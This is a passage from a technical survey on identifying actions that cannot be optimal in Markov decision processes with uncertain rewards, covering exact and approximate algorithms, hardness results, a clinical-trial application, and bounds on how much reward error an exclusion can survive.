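In each state the algorithm switches to the action with the largest gain. It stops when no gain is positive.

Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, describes a version with a suboptimality test, which can discard actions before the algorithm has found an optimal policy. Write $m(s)$ for the largest gain in state $s$. The test discards action $a$ in state $s$ if

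$$\Delta^\pi(s,a)<m(s)-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big(\max_{x}m(x)-\min_{x}m(x)\Big).$$

Later improvements to the policy can add at most $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max_x m(x)$ to the value of $a$, and must add at least $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\min_x m(x)$ to the value of the action that currently looks best. If the value of $a$ is currently lower than that action's value by more than the difference between these amounts, it will remain lower.

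The margin can be too wide for the test to discard anything. In the earlier example with a good and a bad state and $\gamma=0.9$, suppose policy iteration starts with the policy that always plays $a_2$. Switching to $a_1$ once gains 0.45, and the other two states have only one action each, so the margin is $9\times0.45=4.05$ and the test discards nothing. After the switch to $a_1$, every $m(x)$ is zero, so the margin is zero too. The gain of $a_2$ is now $-0.45$, the negative of its action gap, so the test discards it. In every decision process, once the policy is optimal, applying the test once more leaves exactly the optimal actions.

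Pérez gives a worst-case bound of $T\,|S|(|A|-1)$ iterations for this version, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and

$$T=\left\lfloor\frac{|S|}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{|S|^2}{1-\gamma}\right\rfloor+1.$$

With an ensemble of reward functions, the test must restart from the full list of actions for each one, because an action it discards under $r_1$ may be optimal under $r_2$.

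If rounding makes the computed optimal values wrong by up to $\eta$ in each state, a computed action gap can be wrong by up to $(1+\gamma)\eta$. To avoid false exclusions, we should exclude an action only if its computed gap is larger than $(1+\gamma)\eta$ under every listed reward. Apart from rounding, the method is exact for the listed rewards, but it can wrongly exclude an action that is optimal for a mixture of them, as it does with the compromise action B.

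### Mixtures of a few rewards

If nothing follows the choice, as when a language model picks one response, each action needs only one linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software solves quickly. Action $a$ is possibly optimal exactly when there are non-negative weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ that sum to one and satisfy

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\big[r_k(a)-r_k(b)\big]\ge 0\quad\text{for every other action } b.$$

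This no longer works when further decisions follow, because the best later decisions can depend on the weights, so an action's value is no longer linear in them. Lizotte and colleagues handle this case for a fixed number of decisions by working backwards from the last one. With two rewards, $w$ is the weight on the second.

At the last decision, each action's value is a straight line in $w$. A convex-hull routine finds the lines that are highest for some $w$, in about the time it takes to sort the actions. For actions A to D, the algorithm stores the best value at four *knots*, which are the two ends of the range and the crossing points at 0.43 and 0.75. From lowest to highest $w$, these values are 0.80, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.70. The algorithm also stores the actions that are best at each knot, including ties: A, then A and B, then B and D, then D. It excludes C because C is not best at any knot.

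One decision earlier, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the average of the best values in the states it may lead to. An average of piecewise-linear functions can bend only where one of them bends. If the action leads to the state above or to one whose best value bends at 0.5, its value can bend only at 0.43, 0.5 and 0.75. Between neighbouring knots, every action's value is a straight line, so the algorithm runs the convex-hull routine on each interval separately. It can skip an interval if the same action is best at both ends.

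This method is exact if the transition probabilities and rewards are known, but the number of knots can grow quickly. With ten states and four actions, the best value at the last decision has at most 5 knots. An action's value one step earlier can have up to 32, and the best value at that step up to 125. Each further step back can multiply the bound by the number of states times the number of actions. Lizotte and colleagues only merge the lists of knots, which is faster than an earlier method by Barrett and Narayanan that combined every corner of one state's hull with every corner of the next.

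With three rewards, the weights fill a triangle and the pieces are polygons. Lizotte and colleagues divide these polygons into smaller triangles, which keeps the growth rate the same as for two rewards. For more than three rewards, their general worst-case bound is doubly exponential, but they expect most of the pieces it counts to be empty.

To find actions that are excluded in every state, Lizotte and colleagues have to handle states described by a continuous measurement, such as a symptom score $x$. They estimate values by linear regression, so at the last decision an action's value is linear in $x$ when $w$ is fixed, and linear in $w$ when $x$ is fixed. The possible pairs of $x$ and $w$ form a rectangle, which can be divided into the regions where each action is best. They prove that any action that is best somewhere in the rectangle is also best somewhere on its edge or at a point where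 three actions tie, so they only need to check the edges and the three-way ties. Ten actions form 120 triples, and a standard eigenvalue calculation finds where each triple ties. With more measurements or more rewards, the corresponding method relies on a conjecture about systems of polynomial equations.

### Antipsychotic drugs in a clinical trial

Lizotte and colleagues applied their method to data from CATIE, an 18-month trial that compared sequences of drugs for schizophrenia. In the part of the data they used, the trial assigned each patient at random to one of five drugs in Phase 1. Patients who stopped taking their first drug could move to Phase 2, where the options depended on whether it had failed to control their symptoms or had caused intolerable side effects. The rewards were percentile scores for symptoms, body weight and quality of life, and higher scores were better. The table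 shows which drugs the method excluded at every symptom level.

| Patients | Drugs compared | Excluded with symptoms and weight | Excluded after adding quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | olanzapine, perphenazine, quetiapine, risperidone, ziprasidone | perphenazine, quetiapine | none |
| Phase 2, after side effects | olanzapine, quetiapine, risperidone, ziprasidone | quetiapine | quetiapine |
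| Phase 2, after lack of effect | clozapine, or one of olanzapine, quetiapine and risperidone | none | none |

At each of the three symptom levels the paper plots for Phase 1, olanzapine was best for patients who cared only about symptoms, and ziprasidone was best for those who cared only about weight. Adding quality of life enlarged the uncertainty set and removed both Phase 1 exclusions, because each of the five drugs was now best for some combination of symptom level and weighting. At the median symptom level, however, the method still excluded quetiapine, risperidone and perphenazine. The analysis didn't correct for bias from missing data or measure the statistical uncertainty of its recommendations, so estimation errors could have produced both false and missed exclusions.

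Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, later criticised this method as "overly eager to eliminate actions". They give an example of four actions with expected rewards of (1, 9), (9, 1), (4.9, 4.9) and (4.6, 4.6). These could be treatments scored for symptom relief and freedom from side effects. At equal weights, the two extreme treatments are each worth 5 and the better moderate one is worth 4.9. At any other weights, the better moderate treatment is still worth 4.9, but one of the extreme treatments is worth more than 5. The method therefore excludes both moderate treatments, but Lizotte and Laber want doctors to see at least the better one.

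Whether excluding it is a mistake depends on the patient. For someone whose preferences are a weighted sum of the two scores, another treatment is always better by at least 0.1. But no weighted sum represents the preferences of a patient who could not tolerate a score of 1 on either scale, so the mistake is then in the uncertainty set, not the calculation. Lizotte and Laber also object that the method assumes the same weights at every later decision, although a patient's priorities may change after trying a drug. Their alternative starts from a weaker rule, which removes a treatment only if another is at least as good on both scales and better on one. This removes only the fourth treatment, and they would consider keeping even that one, since it is nearly as good as the third and might be cheaper or suit a patient with an allergy.

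### A polytope of rewards

When the reward has many free entries, keeping track of every bend in the value functions becomes impractical. Regan and Boutilier instead look for all the nondominated policies, meaning those that are optimal for at least one reward in the polytope. Their purpose is to speed up the calculation of minimax regret, since the policy that causes the most regret is always nondominated. Their algorithm, piWitness, builds up a collection $\Gamma$:

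1. Pick any reward in the polytope, solve the decision process and put the optimal policy in $\Gamma$.
2. Take a policy $\pi$ from $\Gamma$, a state $s$ and an action $a$. Consider the plan that takes $a$ once if it starts in $s$, and otherwise follows $\pi$.
3. Search for a *witness*, which is a plausible reward under which this plan has a higher return than every policy in $\Gamma$.
4. If there is a witness, solve the decision process for that reward, add the optimal policy to $\Gamma$ and search again. Otherwise, move on to the next state and action.

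The algorithm stops when it has checked every state and action for every policy in $\Gamma$. The search in step 3 is a linear program. Let $\mu^{s,a}$ be the visit frequencies of the modified plan and $\mu^{\pi'}$ those of a policy already in the collection, both written as vectors. The program is

$$\max_{r,\,\delta}\ \delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta\le(\mu^{s,a}-\mu^{\pi'})\cdot r\ \text{ for every }\pi'\in\Gamma,\qquad Cr\le d.$$

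A positive maximum means that the program has found a witness.

Changing one action at a time is enough. Suppose some policy outside $\Gamma$ beats every member of $\Gamma$ under some reward $r$. Then the best member under $r$ is not optimal, so changing one of its actions improves it, and the improved policy beats every member under $r$. The linear program would therefore find a witness.

The algorithm solves about one linear program per policy, state and action, so its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of nondominated policies. There are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, or nearly ten million with ten states and five actions, and in the worst case most of them may be nondominated. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, the number of nondominated policies depended mainly on how many independent parameters the reward had.

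*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) finds nondominated policies by moving between neighbouring regions of the reward polytope. Ng and Russell's inequalities describe the rewards that make a given policy optimal, so each nondominated policy has its own flat-sided region, and these regions fill the polytope. On each side of a region, another action ties with the policy's own choice in some state. The algorithm takes each side in turn, looks for a reward just beyond it, solves the decision process there and checks whether the optimal policy is new. Each linear program involves one region instead of the whole collection, so the total time is linear in the number of nondominated policies. In Oh and Kim's experiments on random problems, the algorithm was typically orders of magnitude faster than piWitness. It only looks for rewards at least a small fixed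 distance beyond each side, so it can miss a region thinner than that.

### From policies to excluded actions

An action can be excluded in a state if no policy in the complete collection takes it there, but only when every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. Otherwise, a policy can be optimal from the start and still take a poor action in a state it never reaches.

Ties cause a second problem. The earlier action M is possibly optimal only because it ties with P and Q at equal weights. piWitness adds a policy only after finding a reward under which some plan does strictly better than every policy already in the collection, so once it has the policies that take P and Q, it never adds the one that takes M. Listing the actions in $\Gamma$ can therefore exclude an action that is optimal only by a tie. The published definitions also differ on ties. Regan and Boutilier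 count a policy that ties for best as nondominated, but Oh and Kim's formal definition requires it to be strictly best.

A further set of linear programs, which neither paper includes, corrects this. For each nondominated policy $\pi$ and each action $a$ not yet on the list for state $s$, solve

$$\min_r\ V^\pi_r(s)-Q^\pi_r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\text{ is optimal under }r,\qquad Cr\le d,$$

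where $Q^\pi_r(s,a)$ is the return from taking $a$ once and then following $\pi$. Since $\pi$ is fixed, both values are linear in $r$. Within the region where $\pi$ is optimal, their difference is the action gap of $a$. Together the regions cover the polytope, so the smallest of these minima is the smallest action gap of $a$ anywhere in the uncertainty set. The action is excluded exactly when that number is positive.

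An incomplete collection can produce false exclusions, even when it is good enough for other purposes. Oh and Kim tested random problems with 64 states, five actions and four reward parameters. These problems had about 10,700 nondominated policies on average, but a version of piWitness that stopped early came within 5% of the true minimax regret with only 72 of them. Many policies share actions, so those 72 may well cover most of the possibly optimal actions, but any they miss would look excluded.

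Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, give an algorithm that limits the loss from wrongly excluding an action. It builds a collection of policies, whose error for a given reward is the difference between the optimal return and the best return among the collected policies. Within the region of rewards where one collected policy is the best of the collection, this error is a convex function of the reward, so it is largest at a corner. The algorithm finds an optimal policy at each corner, adds the one from the corner with the largest error, and repeats until the error is at most a chosen $\varepsilon$. If no policy in the final collection takes $a$ in state $s$, $a$ may still be optimal there under some plausible reward. But for every plausible reward the collection has a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal return, so someone who knows the reward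 can avoid $a$ in $s$ and lose at most $\varepsilon$.

Storing the rewards that the search finds also helps. When new feedback shrinks the polytope, an action remains possibly optimal if its stored reward still satisfies the constraints. Regan and Boutilier use this check for policies and solve a new linear program only when the stored reward violates a constraint.

### Testing a single action

To test one action, we don't need every nondominated policy. We can search directly for a reward that makes the action optimal. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Regan and Boutilier used one in earlier work on minimax regret and found that it scaled poorly. The program below is a standard way to encode the Bellman equations and does not come from their work. The binary variable $z(x,b)$ marks an optimal action $b$ in each state $x$:

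$$\begin{aligned}
\min\quad & V(s)-Q(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & Q(x,b)=r(x,b)+\gamma\textstyle\sum_{y}P(x,b,y)\,V(y),\\
& Q(x,b)\le V(x)\le Q(x,b)+M\big(1-z(x,b)\big),\\
& \textstyle\sum_b z(x,b)=1,\quad z(x,b)\in\{0,1\},\quad Cr\le d.
\end{aligned}$$

The constraints apply to every state $x$ and action $b$. When $z(x,b)=1$, the second line forces $V(x)$ to equal $Q(x,b)$, which is then the largest $Q$ value in that state. $V$ and $Q$ therefore satisfy the Bellman equations and must be the optimal values for $r$. $M$ must be at least as large as any possible action gap. If all plausible reward entries lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$ is large enough. If $M$ is too small, it could remove plausible rewards from the search and cause false exclusions.

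The result is the smallest action gap of $a$ over the polytope. If it is zero, the program also returns a reward under which $a$ is optimal. If it is positive, $a$ is excluded. Solvers that run out of time usually report a lower bound on the minimum, and a positive lower bound is enough to exclude $a$.

Fixing the binary variables fixes the policy and leaves a linear program. The problem is hard because there are many possible policies. One-step problems avoid this difficulty because $Q(s,a)$ is just the reward $r(s,a)$. The action gap is then convex in the reward, like the regret of a fixed policy, and linear programming can minimise it. In longer problems, $Q^*(s,a)$ is itself convex in the reward, so the gap is one convex function minus another, and a search can get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

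According to Regan and Boutilier, Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing a minimax-regret policy over a polytope of rewards is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) show that finding the best deterministic robust policy is NP-hard even when only one terminal reward may differ from its expected value. But Mannor, Mebel and Xu had earlier found an efficient method for randomised policies in the same model when only the rewards are uncertain. Both hardness results are about choosing a policy, so they do not settle how hard it is to exclude an action.

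A relevant hardness result comes from project scheduling. A task is critical if it lies on a longest path through the network of tasks, so that any delay to it delays the whole project. Fortin, Zieliński and colleagues, in *Criticality analysis of activity networks under interval uncertainty*, consider tasks whose durations are known only to lie in intervals. A task is possibly critical if some choice of durations makes it critical. Zieliński and Chanas proved in *On the hardness of evaluating criticality of activities in a planar network* (2003) that deciding whether a task is possibly critical is NP-complete, even for networks that can be drawn without crossing lines.

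The result carries over to rewards by an argument that is not in their paper. It uses a decision process whose first state offers two actions. The first action leads to a copy of the project network, where the agent can follow any path. The second leads to a copy that contains only the paths through the task in question. The reward for each task is its duration, and linear constraints make the durations equal in the two copies. Dummy steps and rescaled rewards cancel the effect of discounting. The second action can never do better than the first, and it does equally well exactly when the task is critical. It is therefore possibly optimal exactly when the task is possibly critical. So for polytopes of rewards, deciding whether an action is possibly optimal is NP-hard whenever later rewards count. The problem is also in NP, because a linear program can check any proposed policy. This is a worst-case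 result, so small or specially structured problems can still be easy.

### Separate intervals for each reward

For a box, write $\underline r(s,a)$ and $\overline r(s,a)$ for the lower and upper bounds on each reward entry. A simple test solves the decision process twice, once with all the upper bounds and once with all the lower bounds. It excludes $a$ in state $s$ if

$$Q^*_{\overline r}(s,a)<V^*_{\underline r}(s).$$

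Raising a reward entry never lowers an optimal value, so for any reward $r$ in the box,

$$Q^*_r(s,a)\le Q^*_{\overline r}(s,a)<V^*_{\underline r}(s)\le V^*_r(s).$$

Any action the test excludes has a positive gap under every reward in the box, so the test makes no false exclusions. Two solutions are enough to test every action in every state.

In one-step problems, this test is the interval-dominance rule, which is exact for a box. In longer problems it can miss exclusions, because it can use a high value of a reward for one action and a low value of the same reward for its rival. Suppose action $a$ gives a reward of 0 and action $b$ gives 1, and both lead to the same state, which gives between 0 and 10 before the process ends. With $\gamma=0.9$, the upper value of $a$ is 9 and the lower value of the starting state is 1, so the test keeps $a$, even though $a$ is worse than $b$ by exactly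 1 whatever reward the shared state gives.

The mixed-integer program would give the exact answer, since a box is also a polytope. A much faster method works when the process has a fixed number of steps, each state belongs to one step, each action has a single certain outcome and all paths end in the same final state. The method first sets all rewards to their lower bounds and computes a rival total for each later state, which is the highest discounted total with which the agent can reach that state without starting with $a$. It then sets the rewards to their upper bounds and follows the paths that start with $a$, dropping any state where the best total on arrival is below the rival total. Action $a$ is possibly optimal exactly when the final state remains. In the example, $a$ reaches the shared state with 0 and $b$ reaches it with 1, so the method drops it and excludes $a$.

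This is consistent with the hardness result, because the project construction depends on constraints that link rewards in different places, and a box has none. The hardness result therefore leaves open how hard the exact test is for boxes when actions have random outcomes.

### Sampling and outer bounds

When an exact method is too slow, one option is to sample rewards from the uncertainty set, solve the decision process for each and exclude every action that was never optimal. Any action that is optimal for a sampled reward is correctly kept, but the sample may miss other possibly optimal actions, so the only errors are false exclusions. If an action is optimal for 1% of the sampled distribution, 100 independent samples have a 37% chance of missing it, and 300 have a 5% chance. In the four-action example, B is best for about 32% of the weights, so ten uniformly random weights miss it only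 about 2% of the time. If an action is optimal only when tied, the set of rewards that make it optimal usually has zero volume, in which case random sampling will almost never find it.

The opposite approach replaces the uncertainty set with a simpler set that contains it, such as a box around a polytope or a confidence ellipsoid. Adding rewards can only shrink the set of excluded actions, so this approach never wrongly excludes an action, though it can miss some that should be excluded.

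Sampling proves that some actions are possibly optimal, and the outer set proves that others are excluded. Only the remaining actions need the mixed-integer program. If there is no time to run it, leaving those actions on the list of possibly optimal actions avoids false exclusions.

| Reward set | Method | Main cost | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite ensemble | Solve for each member and combine the lists | One decision process per member | Exact for the ensemble; false exclusions if mixtures count as plausible |
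| Mixtures, one-step problem | Search for weights that make the action best | One linear program per action | None |
| Mixtures of two or three rewards, several steps | Work backwards with piecewise-linear values | Number of pieces can multiply at each step | None if the model is known; either kind if values are estimates |
| Polytope | piWitness or geometric traversal | Grows with the number of nondominated policies | False exclusions if the collection is incomplete or ties are ignored |
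| Polytope, one action | Mixed-integer program | Exponential in the worst case | None if solved fully |
| Box | Compare upper and lower values | Two decision processes | Missed exclusions, except in one-step problems |
| Any set | Sample rewards | One decision process per sample | False exclusions |
| Any set | Use a larger, simpler set | Depends on the larger set | Missed exclusions |

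## How much reward error an exclusion survives

The methods above take the uncertainty set as given, but its size is often a guess. Someone may believe every learned reward is accurate to within 0.05 when the error can actually reach 0.1, so it helps to know which exclusions would still hold.

Write $\hat r$ for the estimated reward, and take the box of all rewards that differ from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in every entry. The *critical radius* of action $a$ in state $s$ is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the box contains a reward that makes $a$ optimal:

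$$\varepsilon^*(s,a)=\min\big\{\varepsilon\ge 0:\ a\text{ is optimal in }s\text{ for some }r\text{ with }|r-\hat r|\le\varepsilon\text{ in every entry}\big\}.$$

The box excludes $a$ as long as $\varepsilon$ is below this radius. At the radius, $a$ ties for best, so it becomes possibly optimal. An action that is optimal under $\hat r$ has a radius of zero. The definition assumes the transition probabilities are known.

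For the three responses that scored 0.60, 0.58 and 0.45, the radius is half the gap from A's score, because the error can lower A's score and raise the other response's at the same time. B's radius is 0.01 and C's is 0.075. An error of 0.05 lies between the two, so it made B possibly optimal and left C excluded.

When further decisions follow, the gap alone no longer determines the radius. Operations researchers have studied this kind of problem to learn how estimation errors affect the best plan. Tan and Hartman (2011), in *Sensitivity analysis in Markov decision processes with uncertain reward parameters*, derive the effect directly from the Bellman equations. The most useful bounds come from research on reward poisoning, which studies how much someone would have to tamper with rewards to change what a learner does, and the same mathematics applies when the error is accidental.

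### Bounds from the action gap

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proves that if every reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the learned $Q$ values end up within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the correct ones, even if the error changes during learning. For a fixed error, the bound follows from the Bellman equation. Let $D$ be the largest change the error makes to any entry of $Q^*$. The equation adds an immediate reward, which changes by at most $\varepsilon$, to $\gamma$ times an average of later values, which change by at most $D$. So $D\le\varepsilon+\gamma D$, which gives $D\le\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

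Now take an action with gap $g=V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$. In the worst case, $V^*(s)$ falls by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ rises by the same amount, so the gap shrinks by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. It cannot reach zero unless

$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}.$$

The earlier test for boxes compares an action's value under the upper bounds with the state's value under the lower bounds. It gives exactly this threshold when all the intervals have the same width and the task never ends.

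Zhang and colleagues note that their limit on the change in $Q^*$ is tight, since adding $\varepsilon$ to every reward reaches it. But in a task that never ends, that change raises all values equally, so every gap stays the same. To close a gap as fast as possible, the errors must raise rewards throughout the future that follows one action and lower them throughout a different future that follows the other.

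The upper bound comes from constructing a suitable reward. Any table of $Q$ values is the optimal table for exactly one reward function, which we get by rearranging the Bellman equation:

$$r'(x,b)=Q'(x,b)-\gamma\sum_y P(x,b,y)\max_c Q'(y,c).$$

So we can choose the values first and calculate the reward afterwards. Applied to one action in one state, the construction of Zhang and colleagues goes as follows:

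1. Start from the optimal values under $\hat r$. Raise the value of $a$ in $s$ by $g/2$ and lower the value of every other action in $s$ by $g/2$. Leave all other states alone.
2. Action $a$ now ties with the previously best action, so it is optimal under the new table.
3. Calculate the reward $r'$ from the formula. The first term has changed by at most $g/2$ and the second by at most $\gamma g/2$, so no reward entry has changed by more than $(1+\gamma)g/2$.

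Together, the two arguments give

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}\ \le\ \varepsilon^*(s,a)\ \le\ \frac{(1+\gamma)\,g}{2}.$$

An uneven split, which is not in the paper, gives a slightly better upper bound. It raises the value of $a$ by $\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}g$ and lowers the values of the other actions by $\frac{1}{2-\gamma}g$. The values still tie, and no reward entry changes by more than $g/(2-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $g=1$, this lowers the upper bound from 0.95 to 0.91. The lower bound is 0.05, so the radius is still uncertain by a factor of about 18.

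*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) had already derived the factors $(1-\gamma)/2$ and $(1+\gamma)/2$ for a related quantity, the smallest change to the rewards that makes a whole policy optimal. Its bounds use the largest gap among the policy's actions in place of $g$.

### Three tasks with a gap of 1

All three of these tasks have a discount factor of 0.9 and an excluded action with a gap of 1.

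**Two permanent states.** From the start state, one action leads to state X and the other to state Y, and the agent can never leave either. The reward is $1/9$ per step in X and zero everywhere else, so the first action is worth $0.9\times\frac{1/9}{0.1}=1$ and the second is worth 0. If every reward on the way to X and in X is too high by $\varepsilon$, and every reward on the way to Y and in Y is too low by $\varepsilon$, then the first action's true value is $10\varepsilon$ lower than calculated and the second's is $10\varepsilon$ higher. The true values are equal when $20\varepsilon=1$, so the radius is 0.05, the lowest that the bounds allow.

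If two actions lead to the same next state but one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, they differ only in immediate reward. Later rewards contribute equally to both values and cancel out. The actions tie when $1-\varepsilon=\varepsilon$, so the radius is 0.5.

**Stay or stop.** One action ends the episode with a reward of 10, and the other gives 0 and leaves the agent where it was. Staying once and then stopping is worth $0.9\times10=9$, so the gap is again 1. If the true reward for stopping is $10-\varepsilon$ and the true reward for staying is $\varepsilon$, staying becomes optimal when

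$$\varepsilon+0.9\,(10-\varepsilon)\ge 10-\varepsilon,$$

which simplifies to $1.1\,\varepsilon\ge1$. The radius is $g/(2-\gamma)$, or about 0.91, so the improved upper bound is exact for this task.

The stay-or-stop result depends on the assumption that no reward follows the end. If we model the end as a permanent state that gives zero at every step, those zeros may be wrong too. Stopping is then worth $10-10\varepsilon$ in the worst case, and the radius falls to 0.5. The two models give the same values under the estimated reward but allow different errors.

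The tasks differ more as the discount factor increases. The table gives the radius for other discount factors, with rewards adjusted to keep the gap at 1.

| Discount factor | Two permanent states | Immediate reward only | Stay or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

### Why equal gaps differ in robustness

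A plan's return weights each reward by the plan's discounted visits to it, so an error in one reward entry changes the comparison between two plans only to the extent that they visit that entry unequally. If $\pi$ is the best plan under $\hat r$ and $\pi'$ is a plan that starts with the excluded action, errors of size $\varepsilon$ can reduce the lead of $\pi$ by at most

$$\varepsilon\sum_{x,b}\big|\mu^{\pi}(x,b)-\mu^{\pi'}(x,b)\big|.$$

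The sum counts the visits that the two plans do not share. With two permanent states, the plans share no visits and each makes 10 discounted visits, so the sum is 20. If only the immediate reward differs, the sum is 2, one visit for each action. In the stay-or-stop task, stopping now makes one visit to the stopping action, while staying once and then stopping makes one visit to the staying action and 0.9 discounted visits to the stopping action, so the sum is $1+0.1=1.1$. Dividing the lead of 1 by 20, 2 and 1.1 gives the three radii.

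The exclusion of staying in the stay-or-stop example is so robust because the value of staying depends partly on the reward for stopping, the action it has to overtake. If the reward for stopping is too high by $\varepsilon$, correcting it lowers the value of stopping now by $\varepsilon$, but it also lowers the value of staying once and then stopping by $0.9\varepsilon$. Staying forever avoids this loss, and its discounted visits to the staying action total 10. But it starts 10 behind stopping instead of 1, and the two plans have 11 unshared discounted visits in total, so the ratio of the gap to those visits is again 0.91.

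Reversible actions can also have a small radius. Ma and colleagues use a task with two states, A and B, in which staying put gives a reward of 1 and moving to the other state gives 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 9, so the gap is 1. The agent can always move back, but if the rewards in B are too low and those in A too high, it does better to stay in B. Moving from A and then staying in B is worth $9+10\varepsilon$ in the best case, and staying in A is worth $10-10\varepsilon$ in the worst. They tie at $\varepsilon=0.05$, just as with two permanent states.

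The same task shows why results about whole policies can mislead when the question is about one action. Moving is optimal in both states only if its average reward across the two states is at least as high as that of staying, which requires an error of 0.5. Making it optimal to move in one of the states requires an error of only 0.05, because an error in the other state's rewards can help.

Randomness in the transitions usually makes exclusions more robust, because different actions then lead to some of the same states. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, measure this by the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs:

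$$\alpha=\min_{s,a,s',a'}\sum_x\min\big(P(s,a,x),\,P(s',a',x)\big).$$

If every action has a 50% chance of returning the agent to the same starting point, $\alpha$ is at least 0.5. For a policy that specifies an action in every state, they prove a lower bound with the factor $(1-\gamma+\gamma\alpha)/2$ in place of $(1-\gamma)/2$. The same factor applies to a single action, although the paper does not state this:

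$$\varepsilon^*(s,a)\ge\frac{(1-\gamma+\gamma\alpha)\,g}{2}.$$

A change in later values affects the gap between two actions only if it differs between the states they lead to. Since any two actions share at least a fraction $\alpha$ of their next-state probability, each step into the future multiplies this difference by at most $\gamma(1-\alpha)$, rather than $\gamma$. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a gap of 1, this raises the guaranteed radius from 0.05 to 0.275.

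With overlap, the bound also stays above zero as the discount factor approaches 1, with a limit of $\alpha g/2$. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), by the same team, finds the matching factor of $\alpha/2$ for agents that maximise their average reward per step. If some actions lead to separate permanent states, $\alpha$ is zero and the bound gives nothing extra.

### Irreversible actions with large gaps

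Exclusions of irreversible actions can be robust to reward error. Their radius is small relative to the gap, but the gap is often large because the loss continues at every later step.

Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step as long as someone maintains it. Neglecting it earns 0 and breaks it permanently, after which every step earns 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, maintaining the machine is worth 10 and neglecting it is worth 0, so the gap is 10. The two futures share no visits, so the radius is $10/20=0.5$. An action that loses 1 reward once and has no later effect has the same radius, even though its gap is only 1.

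More generally, if an irreversible action lowers the reward by $d$ at every step from now on and the two futures share no visits, its gap is $d/(1-\gamma)$ and its radius is $d/2$, whatever the discount factor. Such an exclusion is fragile when the difference per step is small, such as the one-ninth between states X and Y.

Exclusions with a smaller radius also take more data to confirm. Halving the width of the intervals that Lindner and colleagues derive takes about four times as many observations, so confirming an exclusion with a radius of 0.05 takes about 100 times as many as confirming one with a radius of 0.5, even if both actions have a gap of 1.

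Based on their lower bound, Zhang and colleagues recommend that designers choose rewards that leave large gaps between the best actions and the rest. This works if the possible error has a fixed size. Multiplying all of a learned reward model's scores by ten multiplies the gaps, the radii and the errors by ten, so the exclusions are no safer.

### Finding the exact radius

If actions don't affect the transitions, the radius is exactly half the gap. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) points out that each state can then be treated separately, because the agent only needs to compare immediate rewards.

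In other tasks, we can find the radius by modifying the mixed-integer program for testing a single action. We require $a$ to be optimal in $s$ and minimise $\varepsilon$ subject to every reward entry lying within $\varepsilon$ of its estimate. Ma and colleagues use a convex program to find the smallest reward change that makes a given policy optimal, but as before, there are too many possible policies to check each one.

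Banihashem and colleagues run into the same difficulty with a related problem, finding the smallest change to a reward that makes every nearly optimal policy avoid certain forbidden actions. They prove that even finding an approximate answer is NP-hard. Their change has to work for a whole set of policies, and they measure its size by Euclidean distance, so the proof does not show how hard it is to find the critical radius of one action.

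The choice of distance also affects the answer. In a box, each score can be wrong by the full $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others, so additional good responses don't make an exclusion more robust. C's radius is 0.075 whether or not B is available. Euclidean distance adds up the squared errors. Without B, the scores of A and C both have to move to 0.525 to tie, a distance of 0.106. With B available, all three scores have to move to about 0.543, and the distance rises to 0.115.

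### Exclusions disappear in steps

Once we know every action's critical radius, we know how the excluded set shrinks as the error grows. The number of exclusions at error $\varepsilon$ is

$$N(\varepsilon)=\#\{(s,a):\ \varepsilon^*(s,a)>\varepsilon\}.$$

The number of excluded actions is a step function of the reward error $\varepsilon$ that never rises. At $\varepsilon=0$ every suboptimal action is excluded, and the number drops by one at each action's radius, or by more if several actions share a radius. The three tasks with a gap of 1 have one excluded action each. Together they have three exclusions for errors below 0.05, two from 0.05 up to 0.5, one from 0.5 up to about 0.91, and none after that. In the task with states A and B, moving is excluded in both states, and both exclusions disappear at 0.05.

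Finding all the radii may be slow, but solving the decision process once under $\hat r$ gives every gap, and the gaps place limits on the step function:

$$\#\Big\{g>\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big\}\ \le\ N(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \#\big\{g>(2-\gamma)\,\varepsilon\big\}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and an error of 0.05, every action with a gap above 1 is excluded, and every action with a gap of 0.055 or less is optimal under some plausible reward function. Actions with gaps in between need further analysis, because the gap alone doesn't determine whether they are excluded. If most of the gaps fall in this range, we can't tell much from them about how many exclusions will survive.

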